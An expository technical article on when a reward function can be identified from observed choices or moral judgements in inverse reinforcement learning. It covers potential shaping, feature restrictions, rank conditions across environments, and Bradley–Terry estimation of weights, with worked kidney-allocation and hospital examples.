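# Identifying a reward function from human moral judgements by restricting it to chosen features

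## Inferring a reward from choices, and what it means to identify one

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a programmer states a goal as a reward function, which is a rule for awarding numbers, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the highest total. IRL reverses this process, so an observer sees the behaviour and has to infer the reward function. The same approach can be applied to moral judgements. If a person thinks that one patient rather than another should get a donated kidney, an observer can try to infer which considerations, and what weights on them, would lead to that choice. Many different reward functions lead to the same choices, so researchers commonly assume that the function is a weighted sum of a few measurable considerations,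 such as life-years gained or number of dependants, which leaves only the weights unknown.

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some *state*, which describes whatever in the situation bears on the decision, and picks an *action*. The state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A *reward function* R gives a number to every state and action, and in some versions also depends on the next state. A *policy* assigns to each state an action or a set of probabilities over actions. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. It multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so a reward of 10 two steps ahead is worth 10γ² now. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected sum of discounted rewards.

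To infer R from a policy, the observer needs an assumption about how the agent turns rewards into behaviour. Skalse (2025) calls this assumption a *behavioural model* in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the simplest model, the agent acts optimally. In a popular alternative, Boltzmann rationality, the agent takes better actions more often, with probabilities that depend on how much better they are.

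A moral judgement between two options is the simplest case of inferring a reward from choices. There is one state, two actions and nothing afterwards, so discounting is irrelevant, and a judge who follows the reward function R picks the option with the higher R. The description of each option must therefore include anything that matters about the future. For example, "life-years gained" is a forecast about later states, but the judge weighs it as a feature of the option at the time of the choice.

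An observer may be unable to determine R for two reasons. The observer may have seen too few choices, which is a problem of *estimation* that more choices of the same kind will solve. Or the choices may be of a kind that cannot distinguish two reward functions, however many the observer sees, which is a problem of *identification*. If a judge only ever compares patients who have waited equally long, collecting more of her verdicts teaches the observer nothing more about how she counts waiting time. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, formalise this by treating each kind of data as a function f of the true reward. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of that data can separate R₁ from R₂, and the reward is only partially identifiable. They prove their theorems for the limit of infinite data and leave to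 later work the question of how much an observer can learn from a data set of a given size.

### Why so many rewards fit the same behaviour

Russell had seen the difficulty by 1998: as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recall in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not fix the reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this degeneracy and described the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. Their result is easiest to read in the form that Amin and Singh (2016) give it in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and write R as a column of numbers, one for each state. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy, and Pₐ the matrix that results if the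 agent takes action a everywhere. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The term (I − γP)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state under the policy, so the condition means that no departure from the policy leads, on average, to a better next state. The condition is a set of linear inequalities in R, and the rewards that satisfy them generally form a region rather than a single point.

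The region always contains R = 0, because if every state is worth the same, every policy is optimal, including the observed one. More observations do not help, since a constant reward satisfies the inequalities in every environment. From the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell picked one that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by as much as possible. That choice depends on the heuristic, since the observed behaviour is also optimal under the other rewards that fit.

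The choice of units causes a milder ambiguity. Amin and Singh prove that R and αR + c have the same optimal policies in every environment, for any positive α and any constant c added to every state. An agent with rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states behaves exactly like one with rewards (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Hardly anyone would say the two agents have different values, since their rewards differ only in scale and zero point, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

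Potential shaping is less obvious, and it arises only when decisions come in sequence. Give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential, with Φ = 0 for states in which everything is over. Then change the reward for moving from s to s′ by adding

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along any sequence of states, each potential after the first is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, and the discounting makes the two cancel. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This changes the total reward of every sequence from s₀ by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

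A small example shows how this affects the meaning of a reward. A surgeon can prepare a waiting patient and then transplant, with γ = 0.9. If preparing earns 0 and transplanting earns 10, the discounted total is 9. If we then give the state "prepared" a potential of 10 and all other states a potential of 0, preparing earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, transplanting earns 10 − 10 = 0, and the total is again 9. Once the patient is prepared, postponing the transplant by one step reduces the surgeon's total from that point by 1 under either reward. Under the first reward, the transplant matters and preparation is a means to it, but under the second, the surgeon seems to care about preparing patients and be indifferent to operating on them. An observer cannot tell from the surgeon's actions which reward is right.

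In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that shaping preserves optimal policies. They also proved that any other transformation, apart from positive rescaling, may yield worse policies unless one knows more about the task. In a one-step judgement, both options start from the same state and end the episode, so shaping subtracts the same number from each and doesn't change which has the higher reward.

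### What each kind of data leaves open

The 1999 result concerns changes to the reward that preserve the optimal policies in every environment. An observer usually watches an agent in only one environment, where more changes can go undetected. Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes these are for several kinds of data.

| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that go undetected |
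|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| The action probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational agent | Potential shaping; shifts of reward among the possible outcomes of an action that keep its expected reward |
| Noisy comparisons of whole courses of events | Shaping with the same potential for all starting states; changes to transitions that the agent can never reach |
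| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of events | Changes to impossible transitions only |
| Error-free comparisons of any two stretches of events | Positive rescaling and changes to impossible transitions; in some environments, every change that keeps the order of rewards and keeps zero at zero |

Optimal behaviour leaves the most ambiguity about the reward because it shows only which actions are best, not how much worse the others are. The agent avoids both slightly worse actions and terrible ones, so its behaviour doesn't show which are which.

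Surprisingly, the table shows that noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones. In these theorems, the judge errs more often when the two options are close in value, so the frequency of error measures the gap between them. A judge who always picks the better option reveals only an order. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on seeing each pair many times and on the exact noise law, the assumed formula that turns a difference in reward into a probability of choosing, and that many other kinds of noise carry no such information. The observer must also know how sensitive the judge is to differences, because doubling all the rewards and halving the sensitivity gives the same frequencies. Skalse and colleagues also point out that people are rarely either optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

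Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Almost every row of the table is good enough for computing an optimal policy in the same environment, though error-free comparisons are not in some environments. Using the reward elsewhere is riskier. Suppose a treatment succeeds half the time, and compare a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure with a reward of 6 for success and 4 for failure. Both have an expected value of 5, so a Boltzmann-rational agent behaves identically under either. If a better drug raises the success rate to 90 per cent, the expected values become 9 and 5.8, and an agent who could instead have a certain 7 would accept the treatment under the first reward and refuse it under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the reward may depend on the outcome, and the data don't rule out shifts in reward between outcomes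 that leave the expected value unchanged, then the learned reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment's probabilities differ from the old.

Skalse similarly distinguishes between using IRL to imitate an agent and using it to understand what the agent wants. Whether the inferred reward matches the agent's real motives hardly matters for the first use, provided that the imitation is good, but it matters a great deal for the second. Inferring someone's moral weights is an example of the second use.

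### Ambiguity that experiments can remove, and ambiguity that they cannot

Amin and Singh let the observer choose the environments rather than only watch, which allowed them to separate two kinds of unidentifiability. *Representational* unidentifiability covers the constant reward and the choice of scale and zero point. No experiment removes it, because changing the scale or zero point leaves the optimal policies the same in every environment, and a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal. They suggest fixing the scale and zero point by convention, with the worst state at 0 and the best at 1, and requiring an algorithm to recover the reward only when the agent's reward is not constant. *Experimental* unidentifiability is the remaining kind, in which two rewards differ by more than scale and zero point but recommend the same behaviour in the environments tried so far.

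Their example is an agent in a maze who always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a second square, y, is also rewarding, though less so, and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path to x allows. The agent's behaviour in this first maze fits both explanations. Moving the walls changes the agent's route and shows that y is rewarding too. Moving them again shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which gives the observer some idea of the rewards' relative size.

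Amin and Singh tried the older approach of watching the agent in a single maze and selecting one reward by heuristic. Their simulations used a grid of 100 squares, with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. They generated 100 random mazes and tried ten settings of the heuristic. Even the best combination of maze and setting misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5, over half the largest reward.

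Amin and Singh instead assume complete freedom to design environments. They first find the best and worst states from the agent's pairwise choices. For each remaining state, they offer the agent a choice between that state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. They adjust the gamble's probability of the best state by binary search until the agent is close to indifferent. That probability gives the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Since the observer can test many states at once, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision wanted.

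They think it is unrealistic to assume that an observer could arrange an agent's world so freely. The assumption is more realistic for moral judgements than for mazes, because the environments are hypothetical cases and an interviewer can describe any pair of patients. But the method still needs a judge who applies the same reward to every case without error, even when the question is about odds, and real judges make mistakes.

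### The feature restriction, and a judge with one kidney

Even with good experiments, an unrestricted reward function has very many unknowns. Suppose a patient can gain 1 to 40 life-years, have 0 to 5 dependants and have waited 1 to 15 years. There are then 3,600 possible patients, and a reward function with no further structure needs a separate number for each.

The feature restriction reduces this to three. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of measurable properties of the option, its *features*:

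r = w·f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ,

where the list f holds the feature values and the list w, the *weighting*, says how much each unit counts. Ng and Russell already used linear approximations of this kind in 2000, mainly to cope with very large state spaces. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the assumption its classic use. They had tasks such as driving in mind, where people can list what matters but find it hard to write down how they trade one thing off against another. Abbeel and Ng therefore assumed that an expert maximises a linear combination of *known* features, and built an algorithm to learn the task from the expert's demonstrations. Their guarantee is about performance: the resulting policy does nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own reward, though, as Abbeel and Ng concede, the algorithm may never recover that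 reward. So the founding success of the restriction was a success at imitation, and it did not depend on finding the right weights.

For the running example, take a judge who allocates a kidney by

r = 0.2 × life-years gained + 0.5 × dependants + 0.1 × years waiting.

One dependant counts as much as 2.5 life-years, or as 5 years of waiting. Patient A would gain 10 life-years, has no dependants and has waited 3 years, for a total of 2.0 + 0 + 0.3 = 2.3. Patient B would gain 5 life-years, has two dependants and has waited 1 year, for a total of 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.1 = 2.1. The judge therefore gives the kidney to A. An observer who hears only this verdict learns that 5w₁ − 2w₂ + 2w₃ is positive. The judge's weights satisfy this, but so would three equal positive weights.

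Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of the three features rules out some functions that the judge's verdicts alone cannot. For example, r³ explains every verdict as well as r does, because cubing preserves order, but it is not a weighted sum of the features. The restriction also rules out adding a constant to r, as long as no combination of the features is itself constant. Skalse proves more generally that narrowing the set of candidate rewards can never increase the ambiguity and may well reduce it. For instance, if every candidate is nonzero on only a single transition, no two candidates differ by potential shaping. For sequential tasks, whether a particular list of features also rules out potential shaping depends on the rank of a matrix. The proof assumes that the true reward belongs to the narrowed set, and choices that fit some reward in the set are not evidence that it does.

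Restricting the reward to chosen features still leaves its overall scale undetermined. Weights of 2, 5 and 1 give A a score of 23 and B a score of 21, and they produce the same verdicts as weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The exchange rate of 2.5 life-years to a dependant is also the same in both, and such rates are what one wants to know about the judge, so it is reasonable to treat the overall scale as harmless. The all-zero weighting also remains possible, but only because it ties every pair of patients and so never contradicts a choice. Requiring the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1 fixes the scale and rules out the all-zero weighting. The judge's weights then become 0.25, 0.625 and 0.125.

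With a real person, the observer does not have the formula and cannot be sure that one exists. Does any weighting of the listed features reproduce the person's judgements? If one does, is it the only one, apart from scale? If so, does the person actually judge by that weighting, or is it just the best fit those features allow?

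## When a list of features makes the reward of a sequential task unique

An observer who knows the agent's policy and how the environment works can determine exactly whether a second weighting of the features would fit just as well. Tasks with many steps are harder because an agent may choose an action because the action itself is rewarded or because of the situation it leads to, and the choice alone doesn't show which. A list of features can distinguish these reasons, but some lists that look sensible fail to.

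### One agent leaves one free number for each state

The theorems concern an agent that maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability. At each step it receives r(s, a) + λH, where H is the *entropy* of its choice, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probabilities over the actions. H is 0 if the agent always does the same thing and log 2, about 0.69, if it tosses a fair coin between two actions. The number λ sets how much the bonus counts. Such an agent takes action a in state s with probability

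π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ),

where Q(s, a) is the reward for the action plus the discounted value of what follows, and V(s) is the value of being in state s. This is Boltzmann rationality again, now derived from a goal. As λ shrinks towards 0, the agent turns into an ordinary maximiser.

We can use the formula without assuming that people enjoy randomness. Econometricians have long inferred preferences from sequences of choices, under the name of dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that econometricians derive the same probabilities by assuming that people maximise exactly but respond to circumstances the observer can't see.

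Cao and colleagues asked which rewards fit such a policy if the observer knows it perfectly. Take any function v that gives a number to every state. There is then exactly one reward that makes the observed policy optimal and makes v the agent's value function:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the states that the action may lead to. The first term comes from the data. The rest depends on v, about which the policy contains no information. An observer could decide that the agent regards some state as splendid, and the formula would lower the reward for every action leading there by just enough that the agent is no keener to go.

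Counting unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknowns. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknowns, one for each state. The *ambiguity space* is the set of changes to the reward that don't change the policy. Here it contains every list of numbers of the form v(s) − γE[v(s′)]. This is the potential shaping of Ng, Harada and Russell, with −v as the potential, averaged over the next state.

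Economists had found this earlier, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to much more general sets of states and actions, including infinite ones. In that setting, the data cannot rule out potential shaping or changes to the reward in situations that the agent has no chance of reaching.

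An algorithm that returns a single reward therefore fixes a v in some way. Cao and colleagues point out that maximum-entropy IRL, a popular family of methods, in effect takes v to be constant. This amounts to assuming that the agent picks actions only for their immediate reward, and few users of these methods state that assumption.

### Which of the remaining rewards the features can express

*Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) explains the effect of a feature restriction geometrically. A reward is a list of nk numbers, one for each pair of state and action, so it can be treated as a point in a space with nk dimensions. The rewards that fit the policy form a flat surface that passes through the true reward and is parallel to the ambiguity space. The weighted sums of the features form another flat surface, called the *span* of the features, which contains every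 reward the features can express. Only the rewards that lie on both surfaces are still possible.

If the true reward lies in the span, every other candidate differs from it by a list that is in both the ambiguity space and the span. The reward is therefore unique exactly when the all-zero list is the only one in both. The weighting is also unique only if no feature is a weighted sum of the others. Shehab and colleagues prove their theorem for tasks with a fixed number of steps, but the argument is ordinary linear algebra, so it also applies to the endless tasks of Cao and colleagues.

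This means that a single agent in a single environment can be enough. The ambiguity space of an endless task has n dimensions, and the span of d features has at most d. Two such subspaces, placed at random in a space of nk dimensions, meet only at zero when n + d is at most nk. So an observer can usually hope to learn up to n(k − 1) weights from one agent, but with more features than that, an overlap is certain. People choose features for their meaning, though, so the features may not behave like random ones.

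A hospital example shows what can go wrong. Each day a doctor decides whether to keep a patient in place or move him between intensive care (state 1) and the ordinary ward (state 2). Moves always succeed, the discount factor is 0.5 and the process never ends. The observer has two features. *Workload* is 0.5 for a day the patient stays in intensive care and 1 for the day he leaves it. *Readmission* marks a return from the ward to intensive care. Let v be 1 for intensive care and 0 for the ward.

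| State and action | v(s) − 0.5v(s′) | Workload | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, stay | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Intensive care, switch | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ward, stay | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ward, switch | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Adding any multiple of (0.5, 1, 0, −0.5) to the doctor's reward leaves her policy unchanged. More generally, if v equals p for intensive care and q for the ward, adding (0.5p, p − 0.5q, 0.5q, q − 0.5p) leaves her policy unchanged.

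If the observer uses only one of the two features, the policy determines its weight. Any multiple of workload has zeros in the last two places, which forces q and then p to be 0, so only the zero multiple is invisible. The same is true of readmission, whose multiples have zeros in the first and third places. But workload minus half of readmission is (0.5, 1, 0, −0.5), which is the invisible direction in the table. If the observer uses both features, the weights (w₁, w₂) and (w₁ + c, w₂ − 0.5c) therefore produce the same policy for every number c.

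Suppose the doctor dislikes both workload and readmissions, with a weight of −1 on each. With c = 1, the alternative weights are 0 on workload and −1.5 on readmissions, which describe a doctor who doesn't mind workload. If λ is 1, both doctors keep an intensive-care patient there on 57 per cent of days and readmit a ward patient on 23 per cent, so we can't tell them apart however many records we have. Yet the first doctor would accept an extra readmission to save a little more than one unit of workload, while the second wouldn't accept one to save any amount.

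This is because a stay in intensive care adds the same total discounted workload, 1 unit, however long it lasts. A patient who leaves at once adds 1. A patient who stays one more day adds 0.5 that day and 1 the next, which the discount factor reduces to 0.5, so the total is again 1. Workload therefore gives the doctor no reason to shorten or lengthen a stay, only a reason to avoid letting one begin. She decides on a readmission the day before the stay begins, when its workload is discounted to 0.5, so disliking readmissions by 0.5 more has the same effect.

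The overlap depends on a numerical coincidence. If a day in intensive care counted 0.6 units of workload, the two weights would be identifiable but hard to estimate. The doctor with weights of −1 and −1 would keep patients in intensive care on 54 per cent of days, against 57 per cent for the doctor who doesn't mind workload, and an observer would need about a thousand such decisions to notice the difference. Cao and colleagues make a similar remark about their own uniqueness theorem. Since an observer always has to estimate the policy, it matters whether the equations are well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data cause only small errors in the answer.

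### The constant reward, and a test on a grid

The constant reward always belongs to the ambiguity space. So, as in a one-step choice, the features fix the reward's zero point only if no weighted sum of them is a nonzero constant.

Shehab and colleagues tested the criterion on a grid of 25 squares in which a simulated agent takes 15 steps from a corner. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9. In one version, the agent cannot leave the left-hand column until it has climbed past a wall. Without features, the rewards along that column can change a good deal without changing the policy. Shehab and colleagues then assumed that the reward depends on closeness to two landmarks, a burger joint and a charging station, and tried four placements. In three of them, the ambiguity space and the span had only zero in common, so the behaviour of one agent in one environment fixed both weights exactly. In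 the fourth, the ambiguity space and the span had the constant functions in common.

If the landmarks are in opposite corners, the agent's distances to them, counted in horizontal and vertical steps, add up to the same total, 8, from every square. An agent that cares equally about being close to both therefore collects the same reward wherever it goes and behaves like an agent that cares about neither. Only the difference between the two weights affects behaviour. A list of moral features can have the same fault if it includes both "has dependants" and "has no dependants", since every patient scores 1 on one of them and 0 on the other.

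Some restrictions don't require a hand-picked list of features. Researchers often assume that the reward depends only on the state and not on the action, which is the same as having one feature for each state. Cao and colleagues show that one agent is then enough to identify the reward up to a constant exactly when no non-constant function of the state has the same expected value at the next step whatever the agent does. The hospital example meets this condition because staying and switching always lead to different places. However, such a reward can't represent a doctor's objection to readmission itself, regardless of where the patient ends up.

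Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features shrinks the set of candidate rewards. Cao and colleagues remark that merely describing each state by its features makes a model easier to fit without changing the problem much.

### The same reward in a second environment

An observer who doesn't trust any list of features can look for more varied behaviour instead. Cao and colleagues proved that the behaviour of two agents with the same reward determines that reward up to a constant if their discount factors or transition probabilities differ enough. The test for whether they differ enough was awkward to apply, and Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with one based on a count.

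The derivation starts from the formula for r. Each agent has its own policy and its own value function, but the reward is common to both, so for every state and action

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)].

The policies are known. What remains is a set of nk linear equations in 2n unknowns, the values of v₁ and v₂. The coefficients form a matrix that has, for each action a, the blocks

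I − γ₁P₁(a) and I − γ₂P₂(a)

side by side, where P₁(a) and P₂(a) hold the transition probabilities for that action in the two environments. (The minus sign that should stand before the second block makes no difference to the count.) The *rank* of a matrix is the number of its columns that are independent of one another, and it tells how many of the unknowns the equations settle. They can never settle the constant, so the highest possible rank is 2n − 1. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix reaches this rank.

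In simulations, the rank is often high enough to make the reward unique. In all 100 trials with random environments of 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was 35, which is 2 × 18 − 1. On a grid of 100 squares, changing only the discount factor, or only how often the agent's moves went astray, was enough.

The hospital example shows why a different discount factor helps. Suppose a second doctor has the same weights but a discount factor of 0.8. For her, a patient who leaves intensive care at once still adds 1 unit of workload, but one who never leaves adds 0.5/(1 − 0.8) = 2.5, so a long stay now adds more workload than a short one. If she dislikes workload, she will move patients out sooner than if she doesn't mind it, so the observer can tell which weights she has.

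All of this assumes that the two agents have exactly the same reward, which is a strong assumption to make about two people. Rolland and colleagues suggest instead observing one agent as its circumstances change, provided that its reward stays the same and that it adapts to each change.

Cao and colleagues show that one agent may also reveal the reward up to a constant if the task ends at a known time and the reward doesn't vary over time, because the agent's behaviour changes as the end approaches. On the last day at the hospital, a doctor with weights of −1 and −1 has a 62 per cent chance of keeping an intensive-care patient there, compared with 50 per cent for the doctor who is indifferent to workload, because staying adds less workload than leaving.

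A deadline doesn't always remove the ambiguity in the reward. On the open grid, without walls or features, Shehab and colleagues found that the 15-step limit left only the constant undetermined. When they removed every chance of staying on the same square, the ambiguity came back. This is because, if the grid is coloured like a chessboard, the agent must alternate between black and white squares. Every 15-step route then collects the same bonus from the black squares, so the agent's choice of route can't reveal how large the bonus is.

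The deadline also no longer helps identify the reward if the reward may change from step to step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study this case, in which the policy leaves one number undetermined for every state at every time. They look for the reward that changes as few times as possible, or that needs the fewest features when no list of features is given. Both preferences for simplicity are reasonable, but the policy doesn't establish that the agent's reward is simple, so the choice rests on the observer's prior belief.

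### Variables that nobody controls

Rolland and colleagues also found a class of environments in which an unrestricted reward cannot be identified, even up to a constant, however many agents the observer watches. In these environments, the state includes an *exogenous* variable, which is one whose next value depends only on its present value. The weather is an example, and so, for a doctor who allocates kidneys, is the number of organs that donors provide each week. The result holds even if the exogenous variable affects everything else in the environment and behaves differently for each agent.

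The proof adds a fixed number to every reward received in winter and leaves the summer rewards unchanged. The agent's actions don't affect when winter comes, so every course of action gains equally and the agent has no reason to alter its policy. Its behaviour therefore cannot reveal the change, even if the new reward makes it detest winter.

For many purposes this does no harm. An observer who wants to know how a doctor ranks patients doesn't need to know how she feels about weeks with few kidneys. It matters when someone gains control over the variable. If the hospital could pay for a campaign to recruit donors, how much the doctor values a larger supply would be relevant, but her past allocations wouldn't show it. Rolland and colleagues give a separate rank condition under which a partly identified reward still leads to optimal behaviour in a particular new environment.

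The result also implies that a feature depending only on exogenous variables lies entirely inside the ambiguity space, so no observer can find its weight from behaviour, however many agents she watches.

### Features and a second environment together

Rolland and colleagues then combined the two remedies. They added d columns to the matrix for the weights, and rows constraining the reward to be a weighted sum of the features. The features must again be independent of one another. If no weighted sum of the features is constant, a rank of 2n + d guarantees that the observer can recover the reward exactly. If some weighted sum is constant, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n + d − 1.

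Rolland and colleagues tried this on a standard model of investment from corporate finance. A firm has a stock of capital and chooses each period how much to invest. Its productivity is exogenous, drifting up and down regardless of what the firm does. The model has 400 states, from 20 levels of capital and 20 of productivity, and 20 actions. The researchers computed the matrix for two environments that differ only in how volatile productivity is.

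Without features, the matrix had rank 552, but identifying the reward up to a constant requires rank 799. The matrix has 800 columns, so 248 independent changes to the reward go undetected. Adding a separate constant for each productivity level accounts for 20 of them, and the others presumably arise because the two environments are so similar.

They then assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of three features: the firm's sales, its capital after depreciation and its investment. The rank rose to 803, which is exactly 2 × 400 + 3, and the computation recovered the true weights of 1 for sales, 1 for capital and −1 for investment, which costs money. Restricting the reward to these features removed all 248 undetected changes, including the constant.

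The experiment is good evidence that a short list of features can make an otherwise unidentifiable reward identifiable. It is not evidence about the rewards of real firms, because Rolland and colleagues gave the simulated firm a reward that the three features express perfectly. The choice of features also mattered. If the list had included a feature that depends on productivity alone, that feature's weight would have stayed unidentifiable.

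A list of features does not make a reward identifiable in every environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids with the same features but different layouts. Even unlimited feedback in one grid leaves a strictly larger set of possible rewards than unlimited feedback in the other. Identifiability depends on how the features differ between the possible routes. If every route through an environment passes the same number of grey squares, nobody can learn from that environment what a grey square is worth to the agent.

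### What the observer must already know

These theorems assume that the observer knows the policy exactly, along with the transition probabilities, the discount factor and λ. They also assume that the agent follows the entropy formula and that its true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features.

Ignorance of λ does the least damage, since it leaves open only the overall scale of the weights.

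A mistaken discount factor is more dangerous because it can go unnoticed. The doctor with weights of 0 and −1.5, for example, doesn't mind workload. If the observer believes that her discount factor is 0.8 when it is 0.5, the equations for the two features have exactly one solution, with weights of about −0.59 and −1.21, and it reproduces her choices perfectly. He concludes that a unit of workload bothers her about half as much as a readmission does. With the correct discount factor, he would have found that many pairs of weights fit the data. A unique answer may therefore result from the observer's assumptions, and its uniqueness isn't evidence that it is true.

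The transition probabilities raise a similar problem. An agent acts on what it expects to happen, so the observer needs to know the agent's own beliefs about the consequences of its actions. Even if those beliefs are accurate, the observer usually has to estimate the probabilities, and Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors can change the rank of a matrix. They therefore give a safety margin for their two-agent test without features, based on the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix. This value measures how strongly the equations respond to the change that affects them least, other than a constant. If the estimated transition matrices are within ε of the true ones, the reward is guaranteed to be identifiable when this value exceeds ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor.

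Rolland and colleagues admit that people don't follow the entropy formula. They show that their results still hold if another function from a broad class, the strongly convex functions, replaces entropy. They leave open whether this class is broad enough to describe real behaviour. Some assumption of this kind is essential, because strictly optimal choices don't show how much better the best action was than the others.

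An observer can sometimes check the assumption that the reward lies in the span of the features. If no weighting of the features fits the policy, the two surfaces of Shehab and colleagues don't meet, and the observer knows that some assumption is false. The check can reliably expose a wrong list only if the list is short compared with the data. In the investment model, the policy contains 400 × 19 = 7,600 independent numbers and the reward has three weights, so a wrong list would almost certainly fail to fit the policy. In the hospital, the policy contains two independent numbers and the reward has two weights, which is why the observer with the wrong discount factor got a perfect fit.

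Real records are also finite. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects one of the rewards that fit, using a least-squares convention, and proves how closely an observer can estimate it from limited data. This guarantee applies only to the selected reward, which may differ from the agent's own.

Recent work has extended the rank conditions to games, where one player's behaviour depends on another's. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives a rank condition for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds, such as rangers who plan patrols and a poacher who decides where to go. The follower's reward is a weighted sum of d known features. The follower makes only one choice, so the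 equations contain no value function. The logarithm of the ratio between two options' choice probabilities therefore equals a known constant times the weighted sum of the differences between their features.

Each such comparison gives one equation for the weights. When the leader's strategy is fixed, a follower with m options supplies m − 1 equations, so the leader can't recover d weights if m − 1 is less than d. With three features, the poacher would need at least four places to choose from. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games a leader who never varies her strategy can't be confident of getting within a certain distance of the best result, no matter how long she observes the follower. If she instead chooses strategies that make the follower's responses informative, her shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds.

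## Weights from how often each option is chosen

A single choice between two patients shows which one the judge prefers. The results of Skalse and colleagues imply that how often she chooses each patient over many repetitions also shows how strong her preference is, provided the observer knows the probability distribution of the noise in her choices.

The usual noise law is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. It is Boltzmann rationality for two options. The judge chooses A over B with probability

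P = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

If the two rewards are equal, she chooses each patient half the time. If A leads by 1, she chooses A 73.1 per cent of the time, and if A leads by 3, 95.3 per cent. Solving the formula for the rewards, and assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features, gives

log(P/(1 − P)) = w·(A − B).

The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of choosing A, and A − B is the list of differences between the patients' features. The logistic function turns log-odds back into a probability, so the model is also the logistic model.

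An observer doesn't know that the judge's weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. He shows her pairs of patients who differ in only one feature and records how often she favours the patient with more of it.

| The favoured patient has | Frequency | Log-odds | Weight per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 more life-years to gain | 73.1% | 1.0 | 1.0/5 = 0.2 |
| 1 more dependant | 62.2% | 0.5 | 0.5/1 = 0.5 |
| 10 more years of waiting | 73.1% | 1.0 | 1.0/10 = 0.1 |

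Three frequencies are enough to recover all three weights, which also predict her choices between other pairs. In the kidney example, patient A had a total of 2.3 and patient B had 2.1, so she would choose A 55 per cent of the time. Someone who watched her decide once would have a 45 per cent chance of seeing her choose B.

### Which comparisons fix the weights

Suppose two weightings, w and w′, produce the same frequencies in every comparison. Then w·x = w′·x for every list x of feature differences the observer has used, so w − w′ is perpendicular to all these lists. If the lists *span* the feature dimensions, meaning that every possible list of differences is a weighted sum of those used, only the all-zero list is perpendicular to all of them, so w = w′. Otherwise, some nonzero list u is perpendicular to all of them, and w + cu fits equally well for every number c. Drago, Mussi and colleagues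 (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, describe spanning as the usual condition for identifying a linear Bradley–Terry reward.

The condition applies to the differences between patients. Three patients give only two independent differences, because A − C is the sum of A − B and B − C. With three features, the observer therefore needs at least four patients, no matter how many comparisons the judge makes.

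A large questionnaire can fail the condition too. Suppose that in every pair, the patient who would gain five more life-years also has two fewer dependants, while waiting times vary freely. For our judge, these two differences cancel because 5 × 0.2 = 2 × 0.5, so only waiting time affects her answers. A judge who cared only about waiting time would answer with the same frequencies, and no number of such pairs would distinguish the two judges.

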